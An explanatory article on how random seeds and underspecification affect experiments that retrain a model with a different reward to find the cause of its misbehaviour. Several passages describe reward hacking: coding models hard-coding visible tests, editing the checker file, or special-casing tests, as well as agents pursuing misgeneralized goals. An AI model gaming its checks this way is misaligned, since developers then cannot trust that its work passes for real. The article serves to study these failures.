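# Random seeds and statistical power when testing whether a reward caused an AI model's behaviour

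## What does retraining a model with a different reward test?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure starts from some initial weights and changes them in small steps so that the model gradually scores better on its tasks. Each complete execution of this procedure is called a training run and produces one model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a rule or a human rater gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the procedure makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely.

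Training involves several random choices. The procedure draws the initial weights at random, or inherits them if the run continues from an existing language model. It also shuffles the training examples and samples the model's attempts from a probability distribution. One number, the random seed, fixes all these choices, so two runs with the same code, data and reward but different seeds end with different weights. Researchers also use "seed" to mean a run made with that seed.

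After training, developers test the model on new inputs. If these come from the same source as the training inputs, the test is in distribution. Inputs of a kind that never appeared in training are out of distribution, and a model in real use receives many of them.

When a model misbehaves, the remedy depends on the cause. If the reward reinforced the bad behaviour, the developers need a better reward. If the reward was sound but the model generalised wrongly from what it had learned, a new reward may do little, and more varied training tasks might help more. One way to find the cause is a paired retraining comparison, in which the developers train the model again with a different reward, keep everything else as equal as possible, and compare how the models behave. All the runs that share a reward make up one arm, and the smallest version has a single run in each arm.

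### Two explanations for one failure

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a model can come to pursue something its designers did not want. In reward misspecification, which the paper calls specification gaming, the reward itself scores unwanted behaviour highly. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback in training was correct, but the model still competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

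Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a scripted partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it, although following was never itself rewarded. When the researchers substituted a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulating penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count that as a loss of capability, because the agent no longer did anything coherent.

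Under their definition, a model in the test setting must have the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The model provisionally counts as capable if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or brief extra training, would be enough to make it do the task well. Behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as performing some task well, which doesn't imply any inner desire.

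This definition concerns one finished model, not the other models that the same training could have produced. Shah and colleagues discuss those just before the definition, in their general account of misgeneralization. They consider two settings of the weights that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data, a situation known as underspecification. Which one training produces, they write, depends on inductive biases (the tendency of an architecture and training algorithm to favour some solutions over others) and on "random effects", such as the random initial weights. The definition doesn't take chance into account, so a model can be a clear case of goal misgeneralization whether nine in ten reruns would repeat the failure or only one in ten would.

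The same holds for the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which applies to a single policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. To count as goal misgeneralization, the policy must earn low reward in the new environment, and its movements must be more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of "devices", policies that pursue no goal.

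Langosco and colleagues also offer a way to classify failures without retraining. Behaviour caused by a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while behaviour caused by goal misgeneralization scores poorly. In their best-known experiment, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which only reaching a coin earns reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level and so often missed the reward, which means the failure counts as goal misgeneralization rather than reward misspecification.

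The criterion works for CoinRun because the game's code can score any situation. It works less well when the reward comes from human judgement. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If the raters had mostly seen innocuous questions, this could be goal misgeneralization, because the goal "give an informative answer" would fit everything the model was rewarded for. But the raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations, and the model's answer alone isn't enough to do so.

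### The logic of the comparison

The forum post *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts the question more usefully by asking how much one would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. (The field also calls a wrong reward "outer" misalignment and a wrong generalization from it "inner" misalignment.) The post asks this because, when a model misbehaves in a new environment without further training there, the reward it would have earned there can't have shaped it. Only the training rewards and the way the model generalized from them can have done so.

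Retraining a model with a different reward is a crude test of whether the original reward caused a failure. The developers train one arm with the proxy reward, the flawed reward under which they saw the failure, and the other with the intended reward, which rewards what they want. If the failure disappears under the intended reward, they attribute it to the proxy reward, since that was the only thing they deliberately changed. If the failure persists, they attribute it to the way the model generalized, since the intended reward gave no credit for it.

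Blaming a reward for a failure should mean that the reward made the failure possible or more likely, not that it was enough to produce the failure. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where a model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks its answer in another, and can edit both. The model earns the proxy reward whenever the check succeeds. The true reward, which they used only for measurement and not for training, requires the arithmetic to solve the original puzzle. They trained eight off-the-shelf language models on the proxy reward. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. How much more likely a flawed reward makes a failure therefore has to be measured.

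The same study shows why everything else must be equal, including the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, was among the six that did not learn to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 15,600 worked examples, of which roughly 1.2% contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same proxy reward. The model then cheated on more than 96% of puzzles. If one arm of a comparison had started from the original model and the other from the fine-tuned version, the difference between them would have looked like an effect of the change in reward.

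Stopping rules can cause a similar problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained some models on maths and coding tasks in clean environments, and others on the same tasks with a loophole. Training with the loophole continued until the model's reward passed that of its clean counterpart, and only then did it count as a "hacking model". This makes sense for the paper's purpose, which is to build a detector of cheating. But although the models are paired, the comparison can't show how often a loophole leads to cheating, because training continued until the cheating succeeded.

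Persistence is harder to interpret, because it rules out the proxy reward as the sole cause but goal misgeneralization is only one of the remaining explanations. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports another. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to solve coding tasks that each included one wrong test, with a prompt urging it to pass the tests even by special-casing them. They then fine-tuned the model on only the honest solutions, with the urging removed from the prompt. The resulting model special-cased tests more often than before on new tasks from the same distribution. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning traces in the training data, half of which mentioned the test cases and about a third of which stated an intention to pass them. They do not class the result as goal misgeneralization, because the training tasks had no ambiguity that the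 test tasks then resolved. The experiment used only 146 training examples and fine-tuning on selected answers rather than reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. It does show that a failure can persist under correct feedback for reasons other than the proxy reward or goal misgeneralization.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both causes can also operate at once, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the model then generalizes badly. In that case, retraining with the intended reward will reduce the failure but not remove it, so the comparison should measure how much of the failure goes away.

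### A coding model

Suppose a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write short programs. Each task has a description and a few visible tests, which are inputs shown in the prompt with their correct outputs. Each task also has hidden tests, which the model never sees. The proxy reward is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. The intended reward is 1 only if the program also passes the hidden tests.

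A program can pass the visible tests by hard-coding, which means storing the tests' answers and returning the right one for each listed input. Hard-coding earns full reward under the proxy and, on nearly every task, no reward under the intended one.

The outcome is how often the trained model hard-codes on new tasks of a kind that training did not include. Both arms get the same new tasks, with the same visible tests in the prompt. The developer needs a criterion for hard-coding before seeing any results, and could use the one from Khalifa and colleagues. They tested their models on ordinary programming problems, showing at most three tests per problem and hiding the rest. A second language model then flagged any solution that copied specific values from the visible tests or returned fixed values that would pass those tests without solving the general problem.

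A model may still hard-code answers after training with the intended reward. For example, if some training tasks allow only three possible inputs and the visible tests list all three, a stored table of answers is a correct program and passes the hidden tests too. The intended reward correctly rewards that program, and the model may then hard-code answers on new tasks where a table is no longer correct. The model may also have hard-coded answers before this training began, which is a good reason to test the starting model on the new tasks too.

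Y(r, s) is the share of all new tasks of this kind on which the model trained with reward r and seed s hard-codes its answer. A test on a few hundred tasks estimates this share with some sampling error.

The developer chose the proxy reward and can choose another. The seed is arbitrary, and a conclusion about the reward that held only for seed 17 would be of little use. The quantity wanted is therefore an average over seeds:

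effect of the reward = average over s of Y(proxy, s) − average over s of Y(intended, s)

Retraining with a different reward tests the reward's average effect on the models that a training procedure produces. Whether the proxy reward caused one particular model to fail, such as the one the developer released, is a narrower question. The average effect can be large even if that model would have hard-coded its answers under either reward.

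Some invented numbers show what the notation describes.

| Seed | Y(proxy, s) | Y(intended, s) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2% | +39 |
| 2 | 3% | 35% | −32 |
| 3 | 38% | 1% | +37 |
| 4 | 34% | 6% | +28 |
| Average | 29% | 11% | +18 |

If these four seeds were the only ones possible, the proxy reward would raise hard-coding by 18 points on average. A developer who trained both models with seed 1 would see the failure nearly disappear under the intended reward and would blame the proxy. With seed 2, the intended reward would seem to cause the failure. The two runs could also use different seeds. Seed 2 with the proxy reward and seed 1 with the intended reward give hard-coding rates of 3% and 2%, so there would seem to be no failure to explain.

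Real runs do vary under a fixed procedure, though not necessarily by this much. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with loopholes, and the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were cheating. Runs with the same starting model, tasks and settings reached that point at different times, so they predict a distribution of steps rather than a single number. For each of eight such set-ups, they made ten runs and used five to predict the median step of the other five. The prediction missed by 23.5% on average. They measured when cheating takes over, not how often the final model cheats. But if a developer stops every run at the same step, one model could already be cheating on at least half its attempts while another from the same set-up is not.

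A single pair of runs gives one draw each of Y(proxy, s) and Y(intended, s). The difference between them combines the effect of the reward with random variation from the two seeds, and the developer can't tell from these two numbers how much each contributed.

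## Why can identically trained models behave differently on new inputs?

Identically trained models can behave differently on new inputs because training is often underspecified, meaning that it can produce different models that are equally good. The seed influences which of these models a run produces.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define this situation for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers. Suppose the training examples come from a distribution P. The risk of a model f is its average error on new examples from P:

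R(f) = average over examples (x, y) from P of loss(f(x), y)

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, and the loss is a number that grows with the error. Training searches for a model with low risk. Developers then check the model on held-out data, which are examples from P not used in training. F* is the set of models whose risk is close to the best achievable. A pipeline (the training procedure plus this check) is underspecified if it could return many different models in F*.

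D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and which one a search program finds depends on where it starts. Every solution has the same sum, but x − y varies, so the starting point matters to someone who needs the difference.

The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, with the training reward in place of the loss. Suppose the coding model from the previous section can learn to solve every training task. Training could produce a model that always writes an honest program, even when the task is too hard for it and the program fails. It could also produce a model that writes honest programs for the tasks it can solve and hard-codes the visible tests for the rest. Both models would earn full reward in training, even under the intended reward, and testing them on held-out tasks of the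 same difficulty wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Forecasting an epidemic from early data

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example has only two unknown numbers. The SIR model, a standard model in epidemiology, divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −β (I/N) S

dI/dt = β (I/N) S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The parameter β is the transmission rate, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. D'Amour and colleagues generated an epidemic from these equations, then fitted β and D to the infections seen up to an early date. Because the data came from the same equations, wrong equations could not explain a bad forecast.

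Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. The height of the peak, however, depends on the product βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the infected share at that moment:

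peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln βD) / (βD)

Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.1 per day, so that infections double about every seven days. All the following pairs fit.

| D (days) | β (per day) | β − 1/D | βD | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 30.0% |

The forecasts for a city of a million people range from about 4,000 simultaneous infections to 300,000. D'Amour and colleagues' own simulation also produced fits that agreed on the observed data but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

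Their fitting program started from an initial guess for D and adjusted both parameters to reduce the error. Every pair with the right growth rate fits equally well, so the pair the program returned depended on the guess. When they drew the guess at random, the forecasts varied widely, and drawing it from a different distribution changed how the forecasts were spread. Similarly, the average over seeds defined in the previous section applies to one way of drawing a neural network's initial weights, and another way could give a different average.

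More early data would not help much, but data from later in the epidemic would. Once 1% of the population is no longer susceptible, growth slows by 11% for the pair with D = 1 and by only 1.5% for the pair with D = 20. Epidemiologists usually don't wait for later data and instead use outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, which determine D directly.

### The same effect in larger models

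A neural network has far more than two adjustable numbers, often more than it has training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network simple enough for exact mathematics, called a random feature model:

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

The matrix W holds the first-layer weights, which the procedure draws at random. The function σ is a fixed nonlinearity, and training adjusts only the second-layer weights θ. If the network has more second-layer weights than examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and the procedure picks the smallest.

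D'Amour and colleagues analysed the limit in which the number of training examples, the input dimension and the size of the network all grow in fixed proportion. In that limit, models built on two independent draws of the random weights W have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, but their predictions differ almost as much as those of two models with that error can. The researchers then added a small constant shift to every test input, chosen to hurt the model built on one particular draw. That model's error roughly tripled, while the error of a model built on another draw barely changed.

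The shift in this result is a worst case, chosen using knowledge of a particular model to make that model perform badly, so we cannot use the result to predict how much two runs would differ on ordinary unfamiliar inputs. It does prove that models with equal held-out error can have very different weaknesses.

In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues found differences between models of genetic data without relying on such a worst case. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so a model needs only one from each cluster, and the models differed in which ones they used. All of them did about equally well on British participants like those in the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and a model's rank among British participants was only weakly related to its rank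 among the others (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

### Structural and underspecified failures

Besides underspecification, models can fail on new inputs because doing well on the training distribution conflicts with the behaviour that developers want, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. For example, a model that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around some of the suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information, perhaps including things that the doctors knew and the photograph did not show, so the model with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution had to use them. The model loses that information in a clinic where it examines patients before any doctor has marked their lesions. Since any well-trained model would use the marks, every training run should fail in much the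 same way.

In an underspecified failure, F* contains both models that behave well and models that behave badly, and the training data don't favour either. Different runs then fail to different degrees or on different inputs, so D'Amour and colleagues look for variation between runs as well as a drop in average performance.

If the failure is underspecified, developers can look for a better-behaved member of F* without losing performance on the ordinary test. If it is structural, every model that behaves as intended scores worse in training, so developers have to change the data or the objective. A proxy reward that scores hard-coding above honest attempts creates a structural conflict, while one that scores them equally doesn't determine which the model learns.

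### What differs between two runs

The main random choices in a training run are the initial weights, the order of the training examples and the model's sampled attempts. In fine-tuning, only newly added parts may need random starting weights. For example, LoRA saves compute by freezing a language model's original weights and training small added matrices. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used LoRA in its experiments, where the seed set the starting values of some of those matrices and the order of the training text. Some procedures also add noise during training, for instance by randomly cropping images.

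In reinforcement learning, a simulator may also randomly generate the levels or situations an agent encounters. The seed fixes the random numbers used to sample the agent's actions, but each action also depends on the weights. Once the weights of two runs differ, the same random numbers can lead to different actions.

Initial weights and data order each seem to be enough to produce most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training five language models of 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the two sources were independent and their variances added, varying both would have given about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each condition had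 only five runs, but fixing one of the two clearly did not remove most of the spread.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied data order and initial weights separately and compared the resulting ranges of accuracy. Neither affected accuracy on inputs like those in training, but both commonly shifted accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by 10% or more, and by over 90% in the most extreme cases.

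The seed does not control all the randomness in training. Computers round each sum to a fixed number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Large models train on many processors at once, and the order in which their results are added can vary between runs. Two runs with the same seed, code and data can therefore differ slightly after the first few steps.

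Small differences can then grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network for a while, copied it, changed the copy slightly and trained both versions with identical data order and noise. They measured the divergence partly by the loss barrier, which is how much the training loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A barrier near zero means the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. Changing a single weight early in training produced a barrier between the final models, but the same change later did not.

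They also found that pretrained networks, which have already learned from a large general dataset, are orders of magnitude more stable than networks starting from random weights. This helps comparisons that start both arms from one pretrained model, but it does not guarantee stability. Stability varied greatly between tasks, and for some language models more pretraining made the later training less stable. Two models separated by a barrier can also give the same answers, because a barrier measures distance between solutions, not a difference in behaviour.

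*The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator 24 times with the same initial weights, data order and training noise, so that only the order of arithmetic across processors varied. The final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their total size, and one run differed by 33%.

There is also evidence about behaviour in language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models with one billion parameters. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. They correlated these rates between models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

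Two models built on the same pretrained network, differing only in the order of their later training examples, had a correlation of 0.985, compared with 0.814 for two pretraining runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, and the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844. Repeating the seed therefore recovered only a small part of the similarity. Keeping only the initial weights or only the data order recovered none that they could detect, so matching seeds may not cancel the noise in a comparison.

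### Why reinforcement learning can amplify small differences

In reinforcement learning, each model generates its own training data, whereas two supervised learning runs see the same examples, though in a different order. If a model happens to try a strategy early and it earns reward, the model uses that strategy more often and gets more chances to improve at it. The model gets no reward for a strategy it never tries, even if that strategy would have worked well.

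A very small model of training shows how much this can matter. Let p be the share of attempts in which a coding model hard-codes its answer, and suppose hard-coding always earns a reward of 1 while honest attempts at some difficult tasks earn 0. Let one adjustable number z control p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average reward rises with z at the rate p(1 − p). Training that follows this slope with learning rate η moves z at the rate ηp(1 − p), and so moves p at the rate

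dp/dt = η p² (1 − p)²

For comparison, suppose a supervised procedure shows the model examples of hard-coded answers and trains it to make them more likely. Then

dp/dt = η p (1 − p)²

The equations differ only in that the reinforcement learning one has an extra factor of p, because the model learns about hard-coding only when it tries it. Suppose two runs start at p = 1% and p = 2%. The run that starts at 1% takes about 15% longer to reach p = 50% under supervised training, and about 90% longer under reinforcement learning.

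Sampling also makes runs differ by chance. If the model hard-codes one attempt in a thousand and each training step uses 256 attempts, then 77% of steps contain no hard-coded attempt. After ten steps, about 8% of runs would still have had no hard-coding for training to reinforce.

These equations leave out most of what real training does. Many methods rescale rewards or encourage exploration, which changes the numbers. The earlier finding by Deng and colleagues, that repeated runs of one set-up start cheating at different steps, is consistent with this mechanism but doesn't show that it was responsible.

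Reinforcement learning can also make runs more alike. In the example above, every run that samples hard-coding often enough will eventually hard-code nearly always, because hard-coding earns more reward. The seed then affects only when the failure appears. Lasting differences are more likely when both strategies earn the same reward. The simplest methods reinforce every rewarded attempt, so each run drifts toward whichever strategy it happened to sample more. Experiments with agents are needed to find out whether chance can even change the goal that an agent pursues.

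### Experiments from 2019 and 2020

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained copy of BERT, a Google language model, 100 times. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

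The 100 models behaved similarly on ordinary held-out sentences. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. It contains pairs of sentences that share their words but not their meaning, and guessing would score 50%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does.

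| Type of sentence pair | Lowest of 100 runs | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With a conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

For the first four types, the same procedure produced some models that relied on the shortcut almost entirely and others that mostly avoided it. The ordinary test did not reveal this difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that generalised well and those that used the shortcut lie in separate basins.

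By contrast, all 100 models failed on the passive sentences. This doesn't prove that the failure was structural, meaning that the training objective required it. A model that understood passives would presumably have done just as well on the ordinary test, so training did not reward the mistake. All the runs shared the same pretrained BERT and training procedure, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

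D'Amour and colleagues repeated this experiment at larger scale. They pretrained the large version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Ordinary accuracy again stayed within about one point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. Scores on the shortcut test varied widely and had almost no relationship to ordinary accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.07). Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results. McCoy and colleagues could not have seen the effect of the pretraining seed because they used a single copy of BERT.

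Their experiments with images follow the same plan. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also ran fine-tuning 30 times from one copy of BiT, a bigger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs artificially damaged at the highest intensity, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives the average accuracy across runs, with the standard deviation in brackets, both in percentage points.

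| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Among identically trained ResNet-50 models, the standard deviation of scores on pixelated images was more than 20 times that on ordinary images. A limited supply of test images can't explain this, because the ImageNet test has 50,000 images, enough that chance in choosing them would move a score of 19.7% by only about 0.2 points. The variation depended heavily on the kind of damage, and altered brightness produced little of it.

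Ordinary accuracy also did not predict which runs would do well on damaged images. The correlations were all weak, and their confidence intervals all included zero. Fifty runs are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the BiT models did show a modest correlation on ObjectNet (a rank correlation of 0.47). Still, a developer who kept the run with the best ordinary accuracy would have learned little about how it handles pixelated images.

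In a third experiment, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their random initial weights at the start of fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set. But the difference was still larger than chance would readily explain in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave almost the same risk estimates as each other for the four camera types used in training, but clearly different ones for the new camera.

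The same kind of check weakened another of their results. Ten models that classify skin conditions seemed to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. When the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels at random, they often saw variation as large as that for one of these types (p = 0.29), so a small sample could explain it. For another type, they rarely did (p = 0.03). They call these results exploratory. When a stress test has few inputs, it is hard to tell whether apparent differences between runs come from the training or from the test.

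### Does the effect persist in larger models?

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, and larger models might learn more similar solutions. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten seven-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their initial weights. Across 13 standard benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, and the largest value came from a benchmark with only 100 questions. But ordinary accuracy was also stable in the BERT and ImageNet experiments, where the models differed on stress tests. None of the 13 benchmarks was a stress test, so the study doesn't show whether the larger models would differ on one too.

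How much the seed appears to matter depends partly on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models on standard benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the researchers fixed the data order and changed only the initial weights. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage, was among the exceptions, and Madaan and colleagues also found its scores very steady.

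Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model in which training error had spiked. But when models of the same size with different seeds answered multiple-choice questions, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

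Larger models trained with different seeds seem to end up more alike, at least on familiar text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models from the same collection. Models with different seeds first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, although each was still getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest did not. On rare words, the models ended up less alike than before training. The training data contain the least information about these words, so this is what we would expect from underspecification.

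Other evidence suggests that larger models are not always more predictable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. In D'Amour and colleagues' image experiments, the bigger BiT models varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

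Chang and colleagues come closest to a stress test of recent language models. Their full experiment trained 150 models, using 25 mixtures of pretraining data, three pretraining seeds for each mixture, and two seeds for the later safety training. They again compared how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. The average correlation was 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, between models pretrained on different data. The gap between shared and separate pretraining runs was similar at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, so there is little sign that it shrinks with model size over this range.

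The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall than for which prompts it failed on. It accounted for 49% of the variation between models in average failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the seed of the safety training. All three figures have wide margins of error, but they show that a measure such as the hard-coding rate Y(r, s) can respond strongly to a deliberate change in training and still vary a good deal by chance.

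No study of this kind has covered the largest current models, partly because of the cost. Each of Madaan and colleagues' ten runs took about 15,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a processor for training AI models, and frontier models are far larger. Developers who compare rewards usually avoid this expense by starting both arms from one pretrained model, which also removes the variation between pretraining runs. Variation from later training remains, as it did among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, which all started from the same copy of BERT.

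## Can the random seed alone change which goal an agent pursues?

The seed can change which goal an agent pursues, at least for small agents that navigate mazes. How often this happens depends on the test. The same hundred agents can nearly all prefer the same object when researchers offer them one pair, and split when they offer another pair. An agent counts as preferring an object if it reliably goes to it when it could have reached another.

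### Ten seeds with the same result

Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun result appeared in the first section, ran three more experiments of this kind. In one, the agent earned reward only by reaching a yellow diagonal line in a randomly generated maze. It could earn the same reward by looking for something yellow or by looking for a line. The researchers then put the trained agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

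In another maze, the goal was cheese that always lay in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese appeared in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

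Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across ten random seeds. That is good evidence that the behaviour is typical, though if each run had a one-in-ten chance of going the other way, all ten would still agree about a third of the time. The 89% is a single figure, so it doesn't show how much the ten agents differed. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used a yellow gem as the training goal and offered a yellow star or a red gem in the test. The agent chose the star, so the preference for colour over shape held with different objects.

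*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in the maze test with the yellow gem and the red line. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves two or three pixels per square in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent therefore often went to the gem when it could not see the red line.

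This flaw affected all ten seeds. Repeating the training shows whether a result depends on chance in training, but it can't reveal a flaw in a test used on every run.

### A hundred agents in a simpler maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment to remove the flaw. They drew new lines and gems in pure colours, used only 5 × 5 mazes, and removed dead ends so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could run many more seeds.

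Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded its preference, measured as the share of levels in which it reached a given object first, and its competence, measured as the average number of steps per episode. Trained agents needed about 4 steps to reach a goal, while an agent moving at random needed about 96.

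The second number matters because an agent that wanders aimlessly also ends up at the "wrong" object about half the time, which isn't goal misgeneralization. Competence can vary a lot by seed. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports 20 runs in which agents learn to reach whichever goal they are given. Success in the final evaluation ranged from 26% to 67%, and one of the two worst runs had been among the best during training.

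Preference scores also need a baseline, because an agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by testing an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. A score of 80% therefore indicates a full preference, and a score well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding the other object.

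The first agent chose the yellow gem over the red line on 81% of levels and took 4 steps on average, much as in the original experiment. Most of the 100 agents behaved similarly. Several showed no preference between the two objects but were just as competent.

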